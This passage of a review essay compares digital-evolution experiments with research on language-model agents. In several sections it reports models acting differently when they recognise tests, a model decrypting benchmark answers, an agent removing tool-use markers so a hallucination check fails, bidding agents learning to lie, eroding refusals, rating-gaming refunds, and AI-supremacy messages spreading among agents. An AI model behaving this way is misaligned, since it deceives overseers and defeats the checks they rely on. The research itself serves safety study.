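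Lehman and colleagues' collection also contains a stronger case of deception in the biologists' sense. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small robots that had to find food and avoid poison, and each robot could turn on a blue light. Where robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, some of their competitors evolved to light up beside the poison. The robots misled by these signals had evolved their response to blue, whereas the only thing responding in Ofria's experiment was a fixed rule.

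Ofria's organisms had no general idea of a test. They could avoid only the one that had been removing their relatives, so a changed test worked until new mutations let organisms pass it. A system that knew in general what tests look like might adjust to a new test the first time it encountered one.

### Language models that suspect a test

Current language models can, to some extent, recognize when they are being tested. This recognition may appear in a model's output or written reasoning, or only in its internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be more aware of their situation than the company's other recent models.

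Language models acquire this ability differently from the organisms in Avida, which acquired it because Ofria removed mutants that failed one particular test. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including text about tests of AI, and cheema attributes the growth in test recognition to growth in their general capabilities. A model can therefore suspect a test that no earlier version has taken.

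A model can also suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. cheema cites Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, in which an automated judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. But cheema objects that the report gives little information about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

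The experiments that do measure a change in behaviour have conflicting results. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in an environment designed to tempt them into taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2's result resembles Ofria's because the unwanted behaviour mostly disappeared when the model was told it was being tested. peralice describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative.

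Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap at OpenAI. All six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. Ofria's organisms had no beliefs about the purpose of a test, so they could not have been misled in this way.

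A model that recognises a test can also use that knowledge to raise its score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. This is closer to GenProg's deletion of answer files than to playing dead, because the model raised its score by accessing the material used to grade it.

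One response is to make tests harder to tell from real use, as Ofria did with his inputs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes test runs that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. This makes trying to recognise tests less useful, but a model could still misbehave at random, as Avida's organisms did. A model that misbehaves at random in 1 per cent of runs has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 test runs without misbehaving. Catching it may require watching agents in real use, as Ofria eventually did with his population. That is also becoming harder, as *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

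## Open-ended evolution and the part parasites play in it

Exploitation spoils an experiment that has a goal, but it may be useful in a world without a goal, because organisms that live off one another keep changing what each must do to survive. Researchers have tried to use this pressure to make artificial evolution open-ended, so that it keeps producing new kinds of organism or behaviour instead of settling into a final state. Judging whether they have succeeded requires deciding what counts as new.

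### Definitions and measures

Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, list four things a system might keep producing: interesting new entities and interactions, improvements in the ability to evolve, major transitions (when separate individuals combine into a larger one that reproduces as a whole), and changes in meaning, such as shifts in the keywords that describe industries. They reached no consensus on how best to divide the subject. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that there is still no full consensus on a definition.

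Much of the difficulty in defining open-ended evolution is deciding what counts as "interesting". Packard and colleagues describe a very simple model by Hintze that keeps producing new entities that are all statistically much the same. A useful definition has to exclude this model.

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed counting only novelties that last. The researcher chooses a type of component to follow, such as genotypes, and gives each one a counter, *a*, that rises by 1 for every time step in which the component exists. Three statistics then describe the system at any moment:

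- Diversity, *D*, is the number of components present.
- Mean cumulative activity is the sum of all the counters divided by *D*.
- New activity is the sum of only those counters that lie between *a*₀ and *a*₁, divided by *D*. The lower limit, *a*₀, is the smallest value that suggests a component has lasted because it is useful.

If three genotypes have existed for 10, 4 and 1 steps, *D* is 3 and mean activity is 5. If the band runs from 4 to 5, it contains only the genotype with a count of 4, so new activity is 4/3.

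Bedau and colleagues set the lower limit by running a "neutral shadow" beside the real system. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths, but the individuals that reproduce are chosen at random. Genotypes last in the shadow only by luck, so survival in the real system is evidence of adaptation only if a genotype lasts longer there than genotypes do in the shadow.

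A system has no adaptive activity if its new activity is zero. Its activity is bounded if useful novelties keep appearing but diversity stays within limits, and unbounded if diversity keeps growing as well. Bedau and colleagues compared the fossil record since the Cambrian period with Echo, John Holland's artificial world in which agents fight, trade and mate. Only the fossil record showed unbounded activity. But fossils have no neutral shadow, so the comparison assumes that every family of organisms that left fossils was well adapted.

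Later versions of the scheme also count unlimited growth in mean activity as a sign of open-endedness. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) point out in *The MODES Toolbox* that mean activity can grow without limit in a system that produces nothing new. If selection preserves one genotype unchanged, its counter rises indefinitely, while the same genotype soon disappears from the shadow. Using the median instead of the mean helps unless selection preserves more than half the components.

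Dolson and colleagues treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and measure four hallmarks separately: change in the information a population carries, novelty, complexity, and ecology, meaning the diversity of types. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, some of these measures make sense only in Avida. But *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) reports their use on a range of self-modifying systems. It also raises the problem that an open-ended system eventually moves outside any model of its behaviour, and so outside any measure based on that model.

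Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make the observer part of the definition. The observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as organisms or programs, and learns to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing the first *t* artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

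- Novelty: for every *t* and every later artifact *T*, there is a still later artifact *T′* that is harder to predict, so ℓ(*t*, *T′*) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: seeing more of the history always helps, so ℓ(*t′*, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*.

A television showing random static is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the sequence is novel, since the observer may keep being surprised, but it is not learnable, because the old channels don't help predict the next.

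No one can observe a system forever, so Hughes and colleagues allow a system to count as open-ended up to a time horizon. They estimate a horizon of about one month for AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, because its novelty began to level off after about that much training.

### Was Tierra open-ended?

Ray considered a system living if it copied itself and was capable of open-ended evolution. In 1991 he wrote that Tierra's communities showed such evolution.

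Ray's long size-neutral runs kept changing, with stable periods broken by sudden shifts in genome length. He compared this to punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. But once genomes reached 400 to 800 instructions, he did not see communities settle at much larger or smaller genome sizes. Some communities also died. In one, a chaotic period left only a few programs that could reproduce, and their offspring were sterile. Another died abruptly when the mutation rate rose to a high level.

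Counts of genome lengths seem to support Ray's claim. One run of 526 million executed instructions produced 366 different genome lengths, and another of 2.56 billion produced 1,180. If the longer run had also produced about 366 lengths by 526 million instructions, it then added about 0.4 new lengths per million instructions. In a run that favoured large programs, genomes grew past 23,000 instructions. These figures don't show whether the programs were doing anything new.

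Russell Standish tested this in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* by measuring how much of each genome mattered. An instruction counts in full towards a program's complexity if every possible change to it alters the program's behaviour, and adds nothing if no change does. Standish defined behaviour by running programs against one another in pairs. Under this definition, the programs from one long run fell into 26 distinct types.

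The run lasted 6 billion executed instructions, and each program received processor time in proportion to its length. Genomes grew from 80 instructions to 526, but complexity did not increase. The ancestor had a complexity of about 70 instructions, more than any of the other 25 types. A program of 397 instructions that appeared after 3.3 billion executed instructions had a complexity of only about 34.

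This is one run, and Standish allowed that complexity might take longer to build up. But a later pilot study, *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, also found no open-ended growth, though it suggests measuring the complexity of the whole ecosystem instead of individual programs. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Bedau's statistics put neither Echo nor Tierra in the top class.

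Under the definition that Hughes and colleagues use, whether Tierra was open-ended depends on what the observer is trying to predict. An observer predicting the exact code in the soup would have kept being surprised, but one predicting how programs survived and reproduced would have seen mostly variations on earlier strategies once parasites, hyperparasites and cheats had appeared. Ray hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, when many new body plans appeared, and Tierra was not open-ended by that standard.

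Tierra's parasites could not have sustained novelty indefinitely, because they often disappeared. Ray (1995) compared runs with different instruction sets and found that parasites generally died out by the halfway point. They lasted longer where programs became less compact, and they survived throughout a run with a lower mutation rate. Ray concluded that new ecological interactions are harder to evolve once programs have shed most of their spare code. Parasites also have less to gain from compact hosts, because a parasite could omit little of a 22-instruction program.

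Even in the run where parasites survived, genotype diversity increased quickly to a plateau and then rose only slowly over a billion cycles. *Evolution and Entropy* attributes the slow rise to the programs gradually shrinking, not to the parasites.

### Hosts and parasites in Avida

Researchers introduced the parasites in Avida themselves, so they can run the same world with and without parasites. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, each for 500,000 updates. In one update, hosts execute an average of 30 instructions each.

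Hosts needed a resource to reproduce and could get it by performing any of nine logic functions. Unlike Avida's standard environment, this one gave no extra reward for harder functions. Zaman and colleagues measured a function's complexity by the smallest number of NAND operations that can compute it. NOT and NAND need one, and EQU, which tests whether two inputs are equal, needs five. Every population began with a single host that could perform only NOT.

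After 2,000 updates, Zaman and colleagues added 400 parasites to half of the populations. The parasites, too, could perform only NOT. A parasite could infect a host only if the two shared a function, so the function that gave a host resources also exposed it to infection. The parasite then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time, and the host would need about five times as long to copy itself.

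EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. The average complexity of each host's hardest function also rose faster and further with parasites. When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through, hosts ended up much less complex than those that kept their parasites, but more complex than those that had never had any.

Complexity rose a little even without parasites. A host had to perform at least one function to reproduce, and the ancestor already performed one of the two simplest, so any random change in complexity from there had to be an increase.

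The effect of parasites is hard to explain as a typical arms race, in which a stronger defence beats every weaker attack and both sides escalate. Here, a hard function protects a host no better than an easy one. A host that performs only NOT escapes a parasite that performs only EQU, just as a host that performs only EQU escapes a parasite that performs only NOT. Hosts could therefore have avoided infection by switching back and forth between two easy functions. Indeed, the first new function that hosts evolved was usually NAND, which is no more complex than NOT.

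### Why hosts did not turn back

Zaman and colleagues argue that the parasite population kept a "memory" of past hosts, in the form of parasites that could still perform functions most hosts had abandoned. Parasites often performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. A host that returned to the function NOT would therefore meet parasites that could still infect it, so it was safer with a function that few parasites performed. Hosts found the easy functions first, so the ones left over were harder.

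They tested this explanation by changing how parasites evolved.

| Treatment | How the parasites changed | Complexity of hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Coevolution | Freely, in response to hosts | Highest |
| Replay | According to the record of an earlier run, whatever the hosts did | Above hosts without parasites, below coevolution |
| Frozen | Not at all, with genotypes fixed in the proportions from halfway through an earlier run | Above hosts without parasites, below coevolution |
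| Challenge | One mutant at a time, chosen to infect the latest host | No detectable difference from hosts without parasites |

In the challenge treatment, the researchers generated mutant hosts and picked one that resisted the current parasite, then picked a mutant parasite that could infect that host. They repeated this for up to 50 rounds. Because there was only one parasite at a time, no older types remained to keep hosts from returning to easy functions. The result fits the memory explanation, but the challenge design also removed competition among hosts, so it cannot show that the loss of memory alone made the difference.

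The frozen and replayed parasites were varied but could not respond to the hosts they faced. Both treatments produced more complex hosts than evolution without parasites, so a varied set of parasites has an effect by itself. The gap between these treatments and coevolution suggests that the parasites' ability to respond also matters. The frozen treatment is better evidence for this, because parasites died out in only three of its 49 populations. In the replay treatment they died out in 30 populations, compared with 12 under coevolution, so some of its hosts may have ended up less complex because they had no parasites for part of the run.

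Coevolution also made hosts better at evolving. Zaman and colleagues took the most common host from each population and tested every possible mutation of a single instruction. Mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts from populations with parasites. The difference was smaller but remained among hosts that performed exactly the same functions. A lineage whose members can change function with a single mutation is more likely to escape the next parasite.

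Even so, the experiment did not produce open-ended evolution. Parasites raised the level at which complexity settled, but they did not keep it rising. The world had only nine functions, of which EQU was the hardest. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts and parasites that performed only EQU, complexity fell at first as hosts escaped the parasites by switching to easier functions. It then levelled off at about the same value as in the populations that had started with NOT.

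### Parasites or rewards

Digital organisms had evolved EQU without parasites in an earlier experiment. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida's standard rewards and then withdrew some of them.

| Experiment | Functions rewarded | Parasites | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski and colleagues | All nine, harder ones more | No | 23 of 50 |
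| Lenski and colleagues | All except one or two simpler ones | No | 124 of 360 |
| Lenski and colleagues | EQU only | No | 0 of 50 |
| Zaman and colleagues | All nine, equally | No | 0 of 50 |
| Zaman and colleagues | All nine, equally | Yes | 17 of 50 |

The simpler functions mattered because EQU reuses their code. Lenski and colleagues traced one population and found that the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and that 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. No particular simpler function was essential, but when none of them earned a reward, selection did not preserve their code. The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it even though they produced more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the populations with all the rewards.

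Fitness did not always rise as EQU evolved. In the traced population, the mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the program that first performed EQU, the program could no longer perform EQU.

The scores of 23 and 17 out of 50 come from experiments that differed too much to show that rewards work better than parasites. Lenski's populations held 3,600 programs and ran for 100,000 updates, while Zaman's had room for 14,400 hosts and ran five times as long. Lenski's programs also gained by collecting functions, whereas each extra function exposed Zaman's hosts to more parasites.

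Comparisons within each experiment are more informative. Lenski's populations failed when intermediate steps were not rewarded. Zaman's failed without parasites because an easy function rewarded a host as much as a hard one, so selection did not favor harder functions. Parasites created that selection pressure without an experimenter having to set the reward for each step, although the experimenters still chose the nine functions and the rule for infection.

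### Language models that write competing programs

In recent work with language models, a record of past opponents has also kept competitors from cycling through the same strategies. Kumar and colleagues named their method for evolving Core War programs Digital Red Queen, after the biological hypothesis that organisms must continually evolve just to keep up with other evolving organisms.

Each round produces one new champion by searching for a program that does well in a battle against all previous champions at once. The new champion then joins the list of opponents and never changes again. GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from April 2025, wrote and revised the programs. Larger models gave no significant improvement in preliminary tests.

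A battle among *N* programs is worth *N* points, spread evenly over its length, and the programs still running at each moment share that moment's points. If two programs fight and one crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. A program therefore scores more by lasting longer and by eliminating others.

Within a round, the search sorts programs into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best program in each cell. This preserves unusual programs that may lead to better ones. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

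They first ran single rounds against each of 294 human-written programs. Without evolution, a program from the language model beat 1.7 per cent of the human programs on average. After evolution, the specialists bred against each opponent collectively beat 89.1 per cent and beat or tied with 96.3 per cent. But a single specialist beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent of the human programs on average.

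Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from 96 different starting programs and tested the champions against 317 programs written by humans. Later champions beat or tied with a larger share of them, and one of the best beat 80 per cent. Champions from separate runs also came to perform more alike against these opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. This convergence is weak and shows only in averages over many runs. If the fitted trend held, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

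Cycles in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A were 77 per cent less common when each champion had to face ten predecessors than when it faced only the latest one. Avida's parasites had a similar effect on hosts, because they put any host that returned to an old function at a disadvantage. But Avida's hosts escaped by specialising, whereas champions in Core War had to beat every opponent on the list and became generalists. Avida's parasites were also generalists, since they too had to cope with many kinds of opponent.

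Some of the slowdown comes from the design. As the list grows, each new champion makes up a smaller part of the opposition, so the task changes less from round to round. Old champions also cannot adapt to new ones, much like Zaman's frozen parasites. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many programs evolve together as a next step. Biases in how the language model revises programs may also have made separate runs converge. A run with the same kind of revisions but random survival would show how much of the convergence came from selection.

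*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) coevolves strategies for a capture-the-flag game. In one late champion, the language model had added rules that reassign attackers and defenders as they move, steer players around enemies and send a defender on patrol. The starting strategy had none of these rules. This is a single selected example, and such tactics may be new to the population but not to the language model.

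### More room for novelty, more loopholes

Evolution can produce something unforeseen only if organisms can affect one another in ways the designer has not listed. Dolson and colleagues describe a test of this by Lisa Soros in Chromaria, a world of coloured circles that must each find a matching patch of colour before they can reproduce. A circle that settles changes the colours that later circles encounter, so new types create new places to live. Soros found strong evidence that continuing change and novelty required this creation of new places to live, the need to qualify before reproducing, and each circle's control over its own behaviour.

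The same freedom creates loopholes. Tierra let organisms run their neighbours' code, and its parasites depended on this, as did the hyperparasites and cheats that followed. The possibilities a designer must check also grow faster than the number of things organisms can do. Ten kinds of action form 45 pairs that might interact unexpectedly, and 100 kinds form 4,950, not counting larger combinations. Hughes and colleagues see a related problem in open-ended AI, which they describe as "increasingly unpredictable by design" and say often lacks a clear objective that people could adjust.

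A designer can limit the danger by giving exploiters only one way in. Zaman's parasites could enter a host only if the two shared a function, and they took a fixed share of the host's time, yet they still drove some hosts to evolve EQU. The drawback of such tight rules was that the world offered only nine tasks, and complexity levelled off.

Exploiting a score is also less likely to sustain novelty than exploiting another organism. Hosts can evolve to escape a parasite, which must then change as well, but a faulty score stays the same until someone repairs it. In Ofria's experiment, Ofria himself acted as the coevolving opponent by changing his method each time the organisms got past it.

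## Selection experiments on language-model agents

Several recent papers describe language-model agents as evolving, but many study a single agent that rewrites its own instructions or memory. An agent that revises itself after a bad result is learning, whereas selection requires a population. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey by Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), separates changes to a single agent's parts from collective evolution, in which agents in a population compete and influence one another.

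Experiments of both kinds have produced exploits, and a few have produced behaviour close to cheating, but none has shown a lineage of agents coming to depend on a host.

### Populations that knew the rule

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, is an early experiment with real selection. Agents played a donor game, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In each round, they were paired at random, and one agent in each pair gave up some of its units while the other received twice that amount. After the last round, the best-performing half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading advice from the survivors.

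An agent that accepts donations and gives nothing is a cheat by the definition used so far. A donor gives up 1 unit for the recipient to gain 2, so by the rule *rb* > *c* selection favors giving only if more than half of the benefit goes preferentially to other givers. Donors were told how the recipient had behaved before, so they could try to favor other givers.

Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5, and fell among those built on GPT-4o. Spreading cheats could explain the fall, but confirming this would require evidence that less generous agents left more successors than generous ones in the same group.

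Two features of the design make the results hard to interpret. The instructions told every agent that the top half would survive, so an agent could plan for selection. New strategies might also have become more or less generous simply because of how each model rewrites advice. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged they could not rule this out.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) applies selection on a larger scale, to 512 simulated users who copy the choices of more successful users. Each user's "genotype" is a language model and an attitude for it to adopt, each with a 0.25 per cent chance of being replaced at random. The population fluctuates around a favoured region of combinations and never settles on one. Selection here changes only how common existing combinations are.

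### Twenty agents in a market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) removed both problems found in the donor game. They wanted to bring a concrete case to the largely theoretical dispute about whether AI systems will evolve out of human control.

Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In every round, all 20 had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submit a number.

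Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for each token, or fragment of text, they wrote. The system removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, the system picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

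These prices put heavy pressure on the first generation. In the accuracy market, an agent must be right 80 per cent of the time to break even, and a new agent goes bankrupt after three wrong answers in a row. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. The founders averaged 309 tokens, so a typical founder would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral control, which served the same purpose as the neutral shadow of Bedau and colleagues. The control had no payments, and in each round the system removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of prompts drawn at random from the whole population. They ran each condition ten times.

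| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

The two markets produced separate populations, with no token-market run ending above any accuracy-market run in either accuracy or token use. Late prompts also differed, with lines such as "Double-check your calculations" in the accuracy market and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" in the token market. The token market's agents still averaged 160 tokens, which loses 60 units a round, so they were probably still under selection pressure when the runs ended.

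If the owner of the token market wanted correct answers, its agents' behaviour was an exploit, because the payment rule rewarded any answer, correct or not. Pilgrim and colleagues are reluctant to call it reward hacking because they never gave the agents a reward function. But an organism can exploit a scoring rule without access to its score, as the sorting program in GenProg did when it returned an empty list. A better reason for caution is that the experimenters expected this outcome and set up the market to demonstrate it.

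The agents could not have become parasites or cheats. They did not communicate or trade, and no agent's income depended on what another did. They also did not copy themselves; a script ranked them by profit and copied the winners' prompts. Profit was therefore an explicit fitness function, even though the selection took the form of a market.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market neither rewarded nor penalized it. Biologists call two traits correlated if they tend to change together because they share an underlying cause, so selection on one also changes the other.

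In this case the shared cause is written working. The experimenters had turned off the model's separate thinking mode, so it could work through five-digit multiplications only by writing out the steps, and the market charged for every step. Across all 1,751 agents, average token use and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.82 within each market and in the neutral control, so selection did not create it.

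A standard equation from quantitative genetics describes the effect. If *a* is accuracy and *t* is token use, the change in average accuracy over a generation is

Δ*a* = *G*ₐₐ*β*ₐ + *G*ₐₜ*β*ₜ

Each *β* is the strength of selection acting directly on one trait. *G*ₐₐ is the heritable variation in accuracy, and *G*ₐₜ is the heritable covariance between accuracy and token use. In the token market, *β*ₐ is zero because agents earn nothing for accuracy, but accuracy still falls because *β*ₜ is negative and *G*ₐₜ is positive.

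The equation also implies that the result would not carry over to a model that could do the sums without writing anything down. Its *G*ₐₜ would be close to zero, so penalizing it for using tokens would do little harm. Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of task, after a pilot in which they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. They chose a correlation that was already well known, whereas developers who penalize one trait may not know which others are correlated with it.

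### Why the agents could not have been strategising

Each agent in this experiment received a system prompt, an arithmetic problem and a tool for submitting an answer. It received no information about the payment rule, its balance or the possibility of bankruptcy. It also got no feedback on whether its answer was right and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts received only the parent's prompt and a request to vary it.

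The market could therefore affect behaviour only by determining which prompts the system removed and which it copied. An agent with a given prompt would have received the same input in either market, so it could not have adjusted its behaviour to the incentives. Agents in the two markets came to behave differently because they inherited different prompts.

A late agent in the token market might well infer from "Silence is mandatory" that somebody wanted short answers. It would then be obeying an inherited instruction, which was common because agents that carried it, or something like it, had stayed solvent.

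### What the neutral control adds

Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent with selection, but selection does not account for the whole rise, because accuracy also rose from 38 to 67 per cent in the neutral control, where survival was random. Accuracy probably rose in the control because a language model asked to vary a prompt tends to elaborate it, and more elaborate prompts lead to more working.

If the same drift occurred in the markets, selection accounts for about 27 of the 57 percentage points gained in the accuracy market. In the token market, accuracy fell 27 points from its starting level but ended 57 points below the control, so selection also offset the upward drift. Comparing the last round with the first would therefore overstate the effect of selection in the accuracy market and understate it in the token market.

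The drift is uncertain. The rise in the control was significant before correction for the paper's twelve tests (*p* = 0.039) but not after (*p* = 0.117). With only ten runs, the lack of significance is weak evidence that there was no drift. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection. The exception is the rise in token use in the accuracy market, which was not significantly greater than the rise in the control.

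The control is less well matched for comparing lineages. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from one founder, which never happened in the control. Death rates were almost the same, at about two per round. But parents in the markets came from the five most profitable agents, whereas parents in the control came from all the survivors. A smaller pool of parents makes descent from one founder more likely, even if profit is a matter of luck. A control that drew parents from five agents picked at random would have been a closer match.

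### Score manipulation in the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines selection in a population with self-revision. The system keeps an archive of coding agents that all run on a fixed language model. At each step it picks a parent, favouring agents with high benchmark scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a child. A child that can still edit code joins the archive with its own score. The score is an explicit fitness function, and the parent is also the mutation operator.

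After 80 steps, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that always modified the latest working agent, whatever its score, and it made less progress. This version is close to a neutral control, since it has copying and variation but no selection by score. However, it also had only one lineage, so the comparison does not separate the effect of selection from the effect of keeping many lineages.

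The exploit appeared in a separate run with a different goal. The underlying model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never used, including reports that all the tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs of three tasks and scored agents on how well they avoided this. Agent 114 got a high score by removing the markers that recorded tool use. It had not stopped inventing tool use, but the check could no longer detect it.

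This is the same kind of exploit as GenProg's deletion of the files that held the correct answers, since both programs interfered with the material used to score them. The agents did this more often when the researchers did not hide the scoring functions from them.

Selection's contribution is less clear. A high score would have made agent 114 a favoured parent, so selection could have spread the trick. But the trick came from a language model's edit, which, unlike a random bit flip, was informed by a stated problem that the model had been asked to improve on.

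### Agents that revise themselves

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, report that competition drives agents towards lying. In their Bidding Arena, two agents compete for a client's contract. Each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines, and the client sees only what the bidders claim. An auditor agent, which can see the profiles, counts the false claims. The study used 50 scenarios and six models, with GPT-4o as both client and auditor.

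After a bidding session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions a single time. No agent was copied or removed, so there was no selection.

Agents that had no explicit permission to deceive won 2–10 per cent of contracts before the revision and 20–48 per cent after it. The share of turns containing a deceptive claim also rose, from 36–64 per cent to 48–78 per cent, depending on the model. By the report's definitions, winning by lying is an exploit, because the client's judgement works as a score and the client cannot check the claims.

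The evidence that lying caused the extra wins is mixed. Agents told to favour honesty when they revised themselves could also win, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract under that instruction. But the auditor counted more separate false claims from some of these agents than from agents given no guidance, although in a smaller share of turns. All the revised agents had also seen a real session, so the experiment does not show the effect of rewriting alone.

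Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in game theory means a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Testing this claim requires a population in which honest newcomers could spread or die out.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, began by studying a single agent whose record of past rewards changed its behaviour. It could solve maths problems with a coding tool, which subtracted 0.7 from its reward, or by reasoning alone, which subtracted 0.2. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2, so an agent that could solve it either way kept 1.0 without the tool and 0.5 with it. After up to five rounds, mostly on easy problems, the agent faced a hard one.

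| Model | Tool use on hard problems, without and with five rounds of experience | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to use tools (DPO method) | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to use tools (GRPO method) | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The agents had learned a habit that was right for easy problems and carried it over to hard ones. Whether this was a mistake depends on the reward for solving a hard problem. Han and colleagues give that reward as 5.0, which makes the tool worth its extra cost if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. But the example instructions in their appendix, shown with a hard competition problem, set the reward for a correct answer at only 1.2. With that reward, the tool would have to raise the chance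 of success by about 42 points.

Han and colleagues then tested whether "collusion" would spread among eight agents in a game where each could invest in a shared pool. If enough of them invested, everyone's capital grew by 20 per cent. If too few did, the investors lost 20 per cent and the others lost nothing. When four investors were enough, the untrained model invested 76.8 per cent of the time, and training against collusion cut this to between 35.7 and 57.1 per cent. The rate then rose as agents saw investment succeed. When six or eight investors were needed, early failures drove the rate down.

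In the terms used for Tierra and the RNA models, the investors are the contributors, and the cheat is an agent that keeps its money while enough others invest, because it gets the same 20 per cent without taking the risk. Within the game as the agents saw it, then, cooperation was spreading, though Han and colleagues present this as alignment breaking down. The same eight agents played throughout and all read the same history, so investing spread by imitation, without reproduction or removal of agents.

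*Your Agent May Misevolve*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), also concerns agents that change themselves. A coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent after it spent three rounds collecting strategies from its own past work. In another test, a single customer-service agent learned from its records to link refunds with good ratings, and exploited the ratings by offering refunds that nobody had asked for.

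### The search for a parasite

The closest thing to a parasite in this literature is text that spreads because agents adopt its ideas and pass them on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied such text in *Mind Viruses*. In one experiment, they planted a message in the instructions of one of six agents sharing a coding project. Some benign messages, such as one about devotion to whales, spread so well that agents dropped their assigned work. A message calling for AI supremacy spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

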